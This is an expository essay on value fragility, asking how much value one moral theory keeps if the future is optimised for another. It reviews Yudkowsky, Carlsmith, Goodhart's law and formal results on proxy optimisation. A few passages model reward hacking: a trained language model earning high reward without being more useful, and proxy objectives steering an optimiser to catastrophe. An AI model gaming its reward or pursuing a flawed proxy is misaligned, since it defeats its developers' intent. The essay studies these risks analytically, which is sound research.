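# How much the best possible future depends on the exact moral theory it is optimised for

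## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Hedonism and the preference view are theories of wellbeing, or what ultimately makes a life go well for the being who lives it. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that its conscious experience is pleasant; according to the preference view, it goes well to the extent that the being gets what it wants. A hedonist and a preference theorist choosing a charity this year will probably choose the same one. Treating a painful disease, for example, ends suffering and also gives patients something they badly want. But if people could one day arrange matter however they liked, including the matter that makes up minds, the hedonist might aim for hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. The preference theorist might instead aim for beings with vast numbers of satisfied wants, whether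 or not they felt much pleasure.

Would the hedonist think the preference theorist's universe was nearly as good as hedonium, or that it wasted almost all the possible value? The same question arises when theories disagree about population size, suffering or time. For each pair of theories, we need to know how different their best universes are, and how much value would be lost, by one theory's standard, if people built the other's best universe.

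The theories do agree at present, though nobody has measured in full how much. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), by the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that studies how to measure and increase wellbeing, points out that someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved has a good life on every plausible theory. Social scientists have separate measures for two of the theories. They use momentary feeling for hedonism, and life satisfaction for a version of the preference view that counts only wants about one's life as a whole. The two measures give mostly similar results about what is good or bad for people, but they differ slightly on money, because a high income raises life satisfaction more than it raises momentary happiness.

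In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call this agreement a contingent fact about our world. The theories agree partly because people mostly help each other by providing things that serve almost any aim, such as money, education or health, and because the things people want for themselves usually improve their experience too. The *ordinary cases* are the choices people face today, on which close theories mostly agree.

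### Value functions, feasible futures and optima

A *value function* is a rule that gives each possible future a number according to one moral theory, with higher numbers for better futures. The numbers must also measure how much better one future is than another, because the question is how much value is lost according to a theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the scale using gambles, with extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if, according to the theory, it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction, and 0.9 if it is exactly as good as a 90% chance of the best and a 10% chance of extinction.

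This works for any theory whose ranking of uncertain prospects meets four conditions. The theory can compare any two prospects (completeness). If one prospect beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third (transitivity). No outcome is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity). Mixing each of two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of the two ranks higher (independence). Some moral theories fail these conditions, for instance by holding that certain outcomes can't be compared. A theory that meets them need not be consequentialist, because it can rank every future and still forbid some ways of reaching the best one.

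Scoring a future at 0.4 on this scale means preferring a coin toss between paradise and extinction to having that future for certain. Anyone who would refuse the coin toss must score the future above 0.5, even if it seems to fall far short of paradise.

The *feasible set* contains the futures that people could actually bring about, given physics and their resources and technology. A theory's *optimum* is the future in that set which it ranks highest. (Moorhouse and MacAskill's "best feasible future" is slightly less strict. It sits at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.)

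Today's feasible set is small, and the good things in it tend to come together. In humans, for example, pleasure, satisfied wants and knowledge go together to a fair degree. With mature technology, someone designing a mind could set each of them separately, and so could create bliss without knowledge or friendship, or a being with every preference satisfied and very little positive experience. Population size would also become a choice to a degree it never has been. A civilisation that ran minds on computers could choose between a few extraordinarily long lives and an immense number of short ones. Theories of population that now seldom affect anyone's decisions would imply opposite choices. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a future of happy but very short-lived beings might even have negative value on a view that subtracts a fixed amount for each life.

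Distant stars would mostly give our civilisation more room, and Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that it could affect 20 billion galaxies. Someone who thinks that more of the best thing is always better will want all of them used for that thing, while someone who would be content with one flourishing planet may leave them unused.

### The retained share

Take two theories, A and B. Write B(x) for the value that theory B gives to a future x, with an empty future at zero. Let a be A's optimum and b be B's optimum. The *retained share* is the value B finds in A's optimum as a fraction of the value of B's own:

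B(a) / B(b)

For example, let A count all pleasure, and let B count only pleasure that comes from something real, such as an actual friendship or discovery. The figures are invented.

| | Value according to A | Value according to B |
|---|---|---|
| A's optimum | 100 | 5 |
| B's optimum | 40 | 100 |

B's retained share in A's optimum is 5/100, or 0.05. A's retained share in B's optimum is 40/100, or 0.4, so the loss need not be symmetric. A loses less here because the beings in B's universe enjoy their friendships and discoveries, and that enjoyment has value under A. B loses more because friendships and discoveries are what have value under B, and the beings in A's universe have hardly any.

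Each ratio uses only one theory's scale, so there is no need to say how many of A's units equal one of B's. A retained share of 0.05 means that, according to B, A's optimum is as good as a gamble with a 5% chance of B's own optimum and a 95% chance of an empty universe. The share is negative if, by B's standards, A's optimum contains enough bad to be worse than an empty universe. It is undefined when B's optimum is the empty universe, as it is on some views where only preventing suffering matters, because the denominator is then zero.

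Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, mentions two goals for which the asymmetry is as large as it can be, "make at least one paperclip" and "maximize paperclips". (Paperclips are the stock example of a worthless goal in writing on AI risk.) A universe full of paperclips completely satisfies the modest goal. So does a universe with only one paperclip, but that universe is close to worthless for the maximiser. Because the modest goal has many optima, how much the maximiser retains depends on which of them the modest agent happens to build. When a theory has several equally good best outcomes, we therefore need a tie-breaking rule to define the retained share.

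Two universes can be completely different and still be almost equally good according to both theories. Suppose A and B both count pleasure, but A adds a 1% bonus for pleasure in music and B adds a 1% bonus for pleasure in mathematics, and the two kinds take the same resources to produce. A's optimum is full of music lovers, and B's is full of mathematicians. The two futures need not have a single being in common, yet each theory's retained share is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. If unconscious machines could do everything that conscious beings do, two universes could also match in nearly every visible respect, down to the scientific papers, while one contained no experience and so had no value according to hedonism.

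### From human values against machines to any two theories

The best-known statement of the idea that small errors in a goal could eliminate nearly all of the future's value is *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morality in detail. He did not object to a strange future. If things go *right*, he wrote, the future looks like a galactic civilisation of beings with incomprehensible pleasures and life stories, but such a civilisation will not appear unless something steers towards it.

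Yudkowsky argued from three imagined minds, each with almost all human values but missing one. The first lacks boredom, so it replays a single highly optimised experience until the end of time. The second values the feelings people most enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third does not value subjective experience, so it makes genuine discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though he admitted he did not quite know whether this was possible. He held that more than one such omission, though not every one, would destroy all value.

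Yudkowsky argued that even a very intelligent mind might not find endless repetition pointless, because human boredom is one particular algorithm that evolution happened to produce. He thought most possible maximisers would explore only as much as was useful for their goals, then repeat the best option they had found.

The argument depends on how human goods combine. If the value of a future is the *product* of its ingredients, setting one ingredient to zero makes the whole worth zero, whereas if it is the sum of three equal ingredients, losing one removes a third of the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the product as one model of how a single flaw could ruin an otherwise great future, but Yudkowsky's examples fit it unevenly. Consciousness plausibly does multiply the value of everything else. Boredom is a much less clear case, since a superb experience repeated a trillion times is not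 obviously worth nothing.

LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares getting values almost right to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which does not reach a person 90% similar to your friend. The analogy explains the claim well but gives little reason to believe it. Phone numbers are designed so that a nearly correct one is no use, whereas a thermostat set one degree too high still leaves the room comfortable. The dispute is over whether a value function is more like the phone number or the thermostat.

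Another difficulty is that some people endorse the futures that Yudkowsky presented as ruined. In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith observes that several of his friends are content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with happy lives in an experience machine, a device that supplies any experience one likes without the reality behind it. If those friends would still think so after reflection, their ideal universe is about as good as paperclips by Yudkowsky's standard. Carlsmith also examines the general argument behind the examples, that two measures can correlate over a familiar range but stop correlating when someone pushes one of them to an extreme. The argument isn't specific to machines, and could apply to two hedonists with slightly different conceptions of optimal pleasure, one of whom wants "hedonium-1" and the other "hedonium-2".

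In the later *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith turned this into a definition. He began with two agents and the values each would hold on reflection, meaning after an idealised process of thinking them through. He then suggested dropping reflection, because an agent that fills the universe with paperclips has still done so even if more thought would have led it to prefer staples. His revised *value fragility* is the claim that if value systems A and B differ at least slightly, a future optimised intensely for A "will be quite low in value according to B", meaning that B's retained share in A's optimum is small.

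"Quite low" has no number attached. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it reaches at least half the value of a best feasible one, and near-best if it reaches nine tenths. Those are reasonable thresholds for judging the retained share. The definition also can't be true of every pair, although it says "any two", because Carlsmith himself gives exceptions. One is the paperclip goals. Another is a value system that includes some concern for how things go by the other's standards. That concern can be easy to satisfy if the system's remaining aims need only limited resources. It makes more sense to read fragility as a claim about what to expect by default, which is how he first worded it.

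Carlsmith separates value fragility from *extremely non-convergent reflection*, the claim that two agents who start with slightly different desires and convictions should be expected to end up endorsing at least somewhat different values. Either claim could be true without the other. A wide range of people might all reason their way to one value system, even though strongly optimising for any *other* system would lead to a terrible future. Or people's values might always differ, without making one person's ideal future much worse by another's standards. Only the two claims together imply that you should be unexcited by your neighbour's ideal universe. Carlsmith did not examine either in depth, but he guessed that small variations on a single person would often converge, and said he would not be surprised to find other people's optimal futures pretty great.

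The size of a target also doesn't determine how likely people are to hit it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them.

### What "slightly different" can mean

Value fragility is a claim about value systems that differ slightly. They can differ slightly in at least three ways, and whether the claim is true depends on which one we mean.

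Two theories might have a *similar formula*. Yudkowsky's examples work this way, since each deletes one item from a long specification. Carlsmith also quotes him on a 1,000-byte exact description of worthwhile happiness, where the value of the result falls rapidly as the bytes mutate. But similar formulas don't guarantee similar verdicts. "Maximise pleasure" and "minimise pleasure" differ by two letters and disagree about everything, including today's charities. Hedonism and the preference view have quite different formulas, yet they would agree exactly in a world where all beings wanted only pleasure. Carlsmith also reports a related objection from the AI researcher Katja Grace, that Yudkowsky's 2009 omissions are rather specific sorts of "slightly different". They show that some small edits are ruinous, but not how many are.

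Theories might instead give *similar verdicts on ordinary cases*. Most well-known pairs of moral theories are close in this sense. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, explains that moral systems all grew out of the same familiar examples (stealing from the poor is bad, giving to charity is good), and that a system that got those wrong would have few defenders. Such agreement is evidence about the familiar examples, but it need not extend to futures full of designed minds, which nobody considered when the theories took shape.

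The third possibility is *similar verdicts everywhere*, across the whole feasible set, in which case fragility is false. If each theory assigns its own optimum a value of 1, and the two never differ by more than 0.01 about any feasible future, then building one theory's optimum loses at most 0.02 by the other's measure, however different the two universes look. The music lovers and the mathematicians are an example. Such closeness is very hard to establish for real theories, because people have the least experience and the shakiest intuitions about the futures that would test it. Hedonism and the preference view agree about treating painful diseases, but nobody has shown that they agree about hedonium, and on the face of it they don't.

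## Why theories that agree on ordinary cases can disagree about the best outcome

When two theories give almost the same number to every feasible future, each loses little if people build the other's optimum, and the proof is short. Suppose A and B never differ by more than some amount e about any feasible future. As before, a is A's optimum and b is B's. Then:

B(a) ≥ A(a) − e, because the theories differ by at most e about a

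A(a) ≥ A(b), because a is A's optimum

A(b) ≥ B(b) − e, because the theories differ by at most e about b

Combining the three lines gives B(a) ≥ B(b) − 2e. According to B, A's optimum is therefore at most 2e worse than B's own. Likewise, B's optimum is at most 2e worse than A's according to A.

The loss can reach the full 2e. Suppose B values one future at 1 and a second at 0.8, while A values both at 0.9 and breaks the tie in favour of the second. The theories differ by only 0.1 on each future, but following A loses 0.2 of the value according to B.

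The proof compares the theories at only two futures, a and b. So if building A's optimum loses half of B's best value, the theories must differ by at least a quarter of that value about one of those two futures. Agreement anywhere else, including about every choice anyone has faced so far, puts no limit on the loss. (The numbers have to be on a common scale. Multiplying all of A's numbers by a constant doesn't change A's optimum, so we can use whichever scale makes e smallest.)

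Value fragility therefore requires a large disagreement about some feasible outcome, and the question is how often similar theories have one. Changing "maximise" to "minimise" is a small edit with the worst possible result, but *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research statement, points out that small changes usually have small effects. If the function is shaped something like a smooth bowl, a tiny change in its parameters only slightly changes the location of the best point and its value, though the claim about value is safer than the claim about location.

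### The shape of the frontier

Suppose two things are valuable, pleasure and knowledge. The *feasible frontier* is the set of possible outcomes in which nobody can increase one without reducing the other. Any theory that gives positive weight to both ranks a point on the frontier highest, so such theories can disagree only about which point is best.

In ordinary cases, theories may have nothing to disagree about. If treating a painful disease produces more pleasure and more knowledge than any other option, the frontier is a single point, and every theory that gives both goods positive weight picks it. Once designers can set pleasure and knowledge separately, they have to trade one against the other. The loss from optimising for a different theory then depends on how much of one good they must give up to get more of the other.

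Suppose the frontier is a quarter circle, p² + k² = 1, where p is pleasure and k is knowledge. Near either end, a future can gain a little of one good while losing almost none of the other. For example, a future with 0.1 units of knowledge can still have 0.995 units of pleasure. A theory that multiplies each good by a weight and adds the results can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, with the weights setting its direction. The theory's optimum is the point where the arrow crosses the circle. If the arrows of two theories differ by an angle d, each theory's retained share, the fraction of its maximum value that it gets at the other's optimum, is cos(d).

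| Angle between the theories | Retained share |
|---|---|
| 10° | 98.5% |
| 30° | 86.6% |
| 60° | 50% |
| 90° | 0% |

If each unit of matter can instead make either a unit of pleasure or a unit of knowledge, the frontier is a straight line, p + k = 1. Under a theory that adds up weighted goods, the best outcome then puts all matter into the good with the larger weight. This is pleasure for theory A, which has weights of 2 for pleasure and 1 for knowledge, and knowledge for theory B, which has the weights reversed. By B's weights, B's optimum is worth 2 and A's optimum is worth 1, so the retained share is 50%. On the quarter circle, the retained share for the same two theories would be 80%.

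If the disagreement is much smaller, with weights of 1 and 0.99 for A, and 0.99 and 1 for B, the theories still pick opposite corners. One universe still contains no knowledge and the other no pleasure, but each theory now retains 99% of its maximum value in the universe the other picks. The smooth-bowl picture is therefore wrong about the location of the optimum, which jumps from one end of the line to the other as the weights pass through equality, while the value lost hardly changes.

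When the frontier is straight and the theories pick opposite corners, B's retained share is its smaller weight divided by its larger one. If the weights differ by a factor of 100, the share is 1%. It could be even smaller if, as some writers believe, the best use of matter produces thousands of times more value than other good uses.

How a theory combines the goods matters too. In the quarter-circle example, if A puts almost all its weight on pleasure, with an arrow only 5 degrees from the pleasure axis, its optimum has 0.996 units of pleasure and 0.087 of knowledge. At that point, a theory that adds the two goods with equal weights retains 77% of its maximum value, while one that multiplies them, so that pleasure without knowledge is worth nothing, retains 17%.

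### Do the tails come apart?

A popular argument for expecting large disagreements comes from statistics. Gregory Lewis, in *Why the tails come apart* (2015), points out that even when one thing predicts another well, the extreme cases of one are seldom equally extreme cases of the other. Taller people tend to do better at basketball, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of American men are taller than that and don't play in the NBA.

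Scott Alexander extended the idea to morality in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). He compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, using a rail map that Carlsmith reproduces. The lines all follow the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but then the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. He argues that moral systems likewise agree about charity and theft, but that if we followed them far enough, utilitarianism would have us fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality would have us sing praises for ever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

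The map illustrates well how different two optima can be. It doesn't show how much a traveller who wanted Richmond would mind ending up in Warm Springs, and the statistics behind the argument suggest that the traveller may not mind much.

Suppose theories A and B each score a million candidate futures, in standard deviations above the average candidate. Suppose also that the scores have a correlation of 0.9 and are jointly normal, meaning that any weighted sum of the two follows a bell curve. The candidate that is best according to B will have a B score of about 4.86 on average. The candidate that is best according to A will have an average B score of 0.9 × 4.86, or about 4.38. The two winners are usually different futures, and typically about six candidates will have a B score above 4.38. But the expected B score of A's winner is still 90% of that of B's winner. This percentage equals the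 correlation, so it would be the same with a billion candidates or a trillion.

Zero on this scale is the value of the average candidate, whereas zero for the retained share is the value of an empty future. These two zero points are close if most candidates are random arrangements of matter that have no value under either theory.

So two theories having different best outcomes isn't enough for fragility. There are two main suggestions for what else is needed. The theories' scores might be correlated only among familiar cases, or the scores might not be normally distributed.

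### When the correlation stops

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it to control something. A 2018 paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, summarised in *Embedded Agency* (2019), distinguishes four ways this can happen. One of them, regressional Goodhart, occurs whenever a measure and a goal correlate imperfectly, as when a coach picks a basketball team by height alone. The million normal scores are another example, in which the damage was mild.

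*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation goes outside the range where the measure and the goal were correlated, into cases that behave very differently. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolating beyond a set of data rather than interpolating within it. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system is scaled up. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes Manheim and Garrabrant's two remaining types. In causal Goodhart, changing the measure has no effect on the goal because the link between them isn't causal. In adversarial Goodhart, opponents game the measure. Neither has much to do with comparing two moral theories, but extremal Goodhart does, because people formed their moral theories by thinking about ordinary cases and the optima lie far outside them.

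The general argument for value fragility that Carlsmith examines assumes that two value functions, A and B, stop correlating once optimisation searches a much larger space of options. If so, knowing that a future is the best possible according to A gives us no information about its value according to B, and we should expect it to be only as good, according to B, as a random point in the space. A random arrangement of matter has roughly no value, so the best future according to A would have roughly no value according to B.

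The weak step in the argument is the claim that the correlation breaks down. Carlsmith himself says that much more is needed on when and why this happens. The conclusion follows only if the correlation disappears. If it fell from 0.9 among ordinary cases to 0.5 among all feasible futures, the calculation with normal scores would give a retained share of about half, which is a serious loss but much smaller than the loss from a future full of paperclips. There is also some reason to expect theories that share a concern to stay correlated. If both A and B value conscious minds, A's optimum is full of conscious minds, which a random arrangement of matter almost certainly isn't.

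### When the differences have heavy tails

Even a correlation across the whole feasible set can mislead. A distribution has *heavy tails* if extreme values are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. Wealth has heavy tails, for example, whereas height roughly follows a bell curve.

Suppose B's scores are normally distributed, as before, and A's score is B's score plus a bonus. The bonus is nearly always tiny, with nine candidates in ten getting less than 0.22, but it follows a power law. For any t above 0.1, the chance of a bonus above t is (0.1/t)³. The correlation between A and B is then 0.996, much higher than in the earlier example. But among a million candidates, the largest bonus will be around 10, while the highest B score will be about 5. The future with the highest A score nearly always ranks first because of its bonus, and its B score is little better than average. Its expected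 B score is roughly 8% of the highest B score.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives general results for a measure that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then the measure and the goal are *negatively* correlated among the top values of the measure. But even a heavy-tailed discrepancy does little harm if the goal's tail is much heavier, because the highest scores then come mostly from the goal.

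Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found the same divide in a model of AI training. Developers often train a language model to earn a reward estimated, with some error, from people's judgements. They usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model's behaviour, hoping to keep the error from doing harm. If the error has light tails, relaxing the penalty lets the best-trained model become as useful as you like. If it has heavy tails, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They also measured the tails of actual reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but they warn that heavy tails are common in real-world applications and might occur in future rewards.

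For moral theories, the "error" is the difference between A's score for a future and B's. Heavy tails would mean that some rare futures are enormously valuable according to A but not according to B. Hedonium might be an example if A is hedonism and B is the preference view. But it's hard to see how anyone could measure the tails, because that would require a representative list of feasible futures and each theory's score for every one. The reassuring measurements by Kwa and colleagues are of reward models and don't carry over to moral theories.

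### Theories that leave something out

Several papers prove theorems about when optimising one value function ruins the world by the standards of another. The papers model AI training, where a person has the true values and a trained system has an imperfect copy, or *proxy*. The mathematics doesn't depend on that setting, so we can read the theorems as being about two moral theories, with B as the true values and A as the proxy.

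*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a case where A is an incomplete proxy for B. B increases with every attribute of the world in the model, such as happiness or beauty, while A increases with only some of them and doesn't depend on the rest. Each attribute has a minimum level, and limited resources make it impossible to increase all of them indefinitely.

Their opening theorem is that if optimisation for A settles on a final state, every attribute that A ignores will be at its lowest level there. If an ignored attribute were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources for an attribute that A counts. That would raise A's value, so the state wouldn't be A's optimum. A hedonist civilisation would therefore remove the last remaining knowledge from the universe if doing so freed resources for even a moment more of pleasure.

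This need not be a disaster. An attribute can require so many resources, or matter so little, that B's own optimum has none of it either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem identifies when disaster is guaranteed. It concerns the set of states that the resource constraint allows and that B values at some level u or above. Suppose this set is *compact* for every u, however low, which here roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worth less than u to B. Then optimising for any incomplete proxy will drive B's value below u, provided that some ignored attribute can fall far enough. Compactness is also necessary for this guarantee. Diminishing returns can ensure it, if the value gained per unit of resources falls towards zero as an attribute grows.

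In one example of the model, a system recommends content to users. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. When the system optimises only revenue and engagement, overall value rises at first, levels off, and then falls below where it started.

The result is not so bad compared with the best feasible outcome, though. The designer's optimum has 5 units of each attribute, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends up with about 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of 14.14. That is 71% of the optimum, the same share as for two theories 45 degrees apart on the quarter circle. How far a state falls below the optimum is a separate question from whether it is worse than the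 starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is mostly about an absolute fall in value, which can grow without limit when the ignored attributes have no floor.

Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition because it is both too weak and too strong. In his example, a world has x units of happiness and y units of beauty, neither of which can be negative, and a resource limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Theory A counts only happiness, while theory B adds happiness and beauty. B's optimum has about 3.32 units of each, a total of 6.64. A's optimum has about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Compactness holds here, but if the world starts with 2 units of each, optimising for A raises B's total slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness is therefore too weak to guarantee that optimising for A makes the world worse by B's standards, because beauty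 can't drop below zero.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every theory on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth takes the same example and passes B's total through an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends. Compactness now fails, but the best future under each theory is the same as before, and A's still has no beauty.

The curve does change how much value is lost. With the plain total, B's retained share in A's optimum is 4.25/6.64, or 64%. With the S-shaped curve, and the state with no happiness and no beauty set to zero, it is about 97%, because both optima are near the top of the curve, where extra goods add little. The possible universes and B's ranking of them are the same in both versions. Only the *amounts* by which B prefers some futures to others have changed, so the retained share can't be derived from rankings alone.

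Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. *Minimal Balance* requires that every state that is best according to B contains more than the minimum of at least one attribute that A ignores. Since A's optimum has the minimum of every attribute A ignores, it can't be B's optimum. The condition seems plausible for most pairs of theories where one has a longer list of goods, but it guarantees only that A's optimum loses some value according to B, and the S-shaped example shows that this loss can be only 3%.

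*Actual Balance* is more demanding. It requires that some attribute ignored by A is above its minimum today, and that B ranks today's world above every feasible world in which that attribute is at its minimum. Optimising for A must then eventually leave the world worse than it is now, according to B. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises the number of papers it publishes. If papers of no significance are worthless in any quantity, the department would do better to carry on as it is. Applied to moral theories, Actual Balance is a large assumption. Someone who values both pleasure and knowledge need not think that today's Earth is better than twenty billion galaxies of bliss without knowledge. They might think so if they consider knowledge essential to any good life, but then the theorem only draws out a consequence of that view.

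### Agreement almost everywhere

Theories can also differ in ways other than leaving out an item, as Neth notes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) addresses a question closer to the one about ordinary cases. If a test shows that A agrees with B almost everywhere, could optimising for A still be terrible according to B?

The model has a set of possible states of the world and an optimiser of adjustable power. At zero power, the optimiser doesn't change the states' initial probabilities. As its power grows, it shifts probability towards states with high values of A, until nearly all of the probability is on states where A is close to its maximum. One such optimiser, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies the initial probability of each state s by e^(r·A(s)), where r is its power, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

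A is *η-catastrophic* for B if, as power grows without limit, the expected value according to B ends up no higher than η. This must hold for every optimiser and every set of initial probabilities in which all states are possible. If η is the lowest value that B gives to any state, A is *catastrophic* for B. A catastrophic A therefore leads to the worst possible state by B's standards, which is much worse than a low retained share.

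Theorem 4.1 deals with a world of N states. B gives each state a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best imaginable outcome, and the theorem assumes that B doesn't give every state the same number and doesn't give any of them a 1. The test is that A and B give different numbers to at most a fraction β of the states. A catastrophic A that passes the test exists if and only if

β ≥ 1/N

If the test tolerates even one disagreement, a catastrophic theory can pass it. Such a theory could match B everywhere except on B's worst state, which it values at 1. Cross and colleagues give the example of a controller that sets two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. A controller that agrees about the three safe settings but values the crash at 1 will cause the crash.

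If some states are perfect according to B, the test can be looser. By Theorem 4.2, when m of the states have a value of 1 and B uses at least three different values, a catastrophic A can pass only if β is at least (m + 1)/N. The more perfect states there are, the larger β must be, because A has to give the worst state a higher value than B does and every perfect state a lower one. Otherwise, an optimiser might choose a state that is perfect according to B.

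Theorem 5.1 moves to a continuous world, where a state is a point in an n-dimensional cube, for instance the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Value functions must now be continuous, with a highest value of 1 and a lowest of 0. The test samples states at random and requires

P(|A(s) − B(s)| > α) < β

so that A and B may differ by more than a tolerance α only with a probability below β. The theorem states that for every B, and for every α and β between 0 and 1, *however small*, some catastrophic A passes.

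The proof constructs A so that it follows B nearly everywhere but has a narrow spike, rising to 1, at a state where B is 0, its worst value. It trims B's highest values slightly, by less than the tolerance, so that the spike is A's only maximum. It also trims the lowest values and adds a downward spike elsewhere, so that A still reaches 0. The spikes are narrow enough that the test has less than a β chance of landing in them.

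For example, suppose the world is a line from 0 to 1, B's value is the position, and the test samples the line uniformly with α and β both at 0.01. A equals B trimmed to stay between 0.005 and 0.995, except for an upward spike 0.003 wide at position 0 and a downward spike 0.006 wide in the middle. A and B agree to within 0.01 on more than 99% of the line, but A's optimum is position 0, where B's value is zero.

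This is consistent with the bound at the start of the section, which requires the theories to be close at every feasible future. At the tip of the spike they differ by 1, the whole length of the scale. The theorem shows that closeness *on average* can't replace closeness everywhere. Testing only the worst state doesn't help much either. Cross and colleagues note that no A that passed such a test could be totally catastrophic, but some would still come arbitrarily close to it.

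Two theories could disagree about the best outcome and still appear to agree in any random test that people could carry out, even if value changes gradually and no tiny change to a universe takes it from worst to best. This is possible because, in a space with many dimensions, a region can be wide in every direction and still be a tiny share of the whole. For example, a region that covers half the range of each of 100 dimensions takes up 0.5¹⁰⁰ of the space, or less than one part in 10³⁰. The test cases can be drawn from any probability density, including one limited to ordinary cases, so the theories could disagree about every case except those people have actually had to decide.

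### The same goods at different rates

The last part of Cross and colleagues' paper is about theories that list the same goods. Under both A and B, more of any attribute is better, and the theories differ only in how much of one attribute is worth giving up for more of another. For example, A might give knowledge twice as much weight as pleasure, while B does the reverse. The set of feasible combinations is bounded, so no attribute can grow or fall without limit.

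Theorem 6.1 says that an η-catastrophic A of this kind exists if and only if there is a point s on the feasible frontier with

B(s) ≤ η

Optimising for any theory that values all the right things leads to a point on the frontier, where no good can be increased without reducing another. But for each point on the frontier, some theory with the same list of goods ranks that point highest. So the worst possible result, by theory B's standards, is the worst point on the frontier. For example, a restaurant might be run by a system that values both the number of meals served and how satisfied the customers are. The system may still choose the end of the frontier where it serves as many meals as possible and nobody is satisfied.

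The theorem also guarantees that optimising for another theory with the same list of goods does no worse than the worst point on the frontier. For a theory that adds pleasure and knowledge with equal weight, the worst points on the quarter circle are its two ends, which achieve 71% of the optimum. If pleasure has twice the weight of knowledge, the worst point is the one with no pleasure, which achieves 45% of the optimum on the quarter circle and 50% on the straight frontier.

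Total catastrophe requires a feasible set with a stranger shape, in which the worst state according to B is also on the frontier. This can happen if the set is a rhombus slanting from top left to bottom right. The top-left corner would be best under a theory that gives most weight to height, and the bottom-right corner would be best under one that gives most weight to width. Each corner can be the worst point in the set according to the other theory. Cross and colleagues call this possible but not very natural. They think it equally unnatural for a feasible set to be "sturdy", meaning that optimising for any theory with the right list of goods could not go even partly wrong. A set whose frontier has only one point is sturdy, and the disease-treating charity might be a small example.

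This result is weaker evidence than it appears that *slightly* different theories are fragile, because theories can share a list of goods and still differ greatly. A theory that values a moment of pleasure a billion times more than a lifetime of knowledge still has both on its list. When theories' exchange rates between goods are close, the frontier examples suggest that the loss is small. Weights of 1 and 0.99 produced opposite universes, but the loss was only 1%.

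These proofs all show that bad proxies exist under certain conditions, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown such proxies to be likely. They say the function in their proof of Theorem 5.1 isn't particularly natural, and they expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To calculate how likely bad proxies are, they would need a probability distribution over proxies. One candidate gives simpler functions a higher probability, but simplicity depends on the language used to write the functions down, and a suitable choice of language can make the probability of any given function almost as large or as small as you like. *Formalizing the fragility of values* offers a guess that a non-trivial fraction of the approximations an AI system might actually end up with would be catastrophic and a non-trivial fraction would be good.

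Philosophers state moral theories in a few words and defend them with reasons, rather than drawing them at random. Nobody has proposed a version of hedonism that arbitrarily assigns very high value to the future a preference theorist ranks worst. If hedonism and the preference view disagree badly about each other's best futures, it will be because of what each counts as good and how much of one good is left when people use all their resources to produce the other.

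## Pleasure, satisfied preferences and objective goods as targets

If people used every available star to produce pleasure, any satisfied preferences would be by-products. How much a preference theorist would lose depends on how large those by-products are, which in turn depends on what each theory counts as good and how efficiently a designer can produce that good alone.

The hedonist Jeremy Bentham, who founded utilitarianism, wrote that nature has placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hedonism*). Philosophers usually discuss hedonism alongside the preference view and a third family of theories, *objective-list views*, according to which some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a being whether or not it enjoys or desires them. The philosopher Theron Pummer (2017) notes that most people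 who hold a list view put pleasure on the list, so they disagree with hedonists only about whether anything else is good for us.

Health, money and education usually promote pleasure, satisfied preferences and objective goods. A girl who learns to read, for example, gains knowledge, and later she will probably earn more, get more of what she wants and have more to enjoy.

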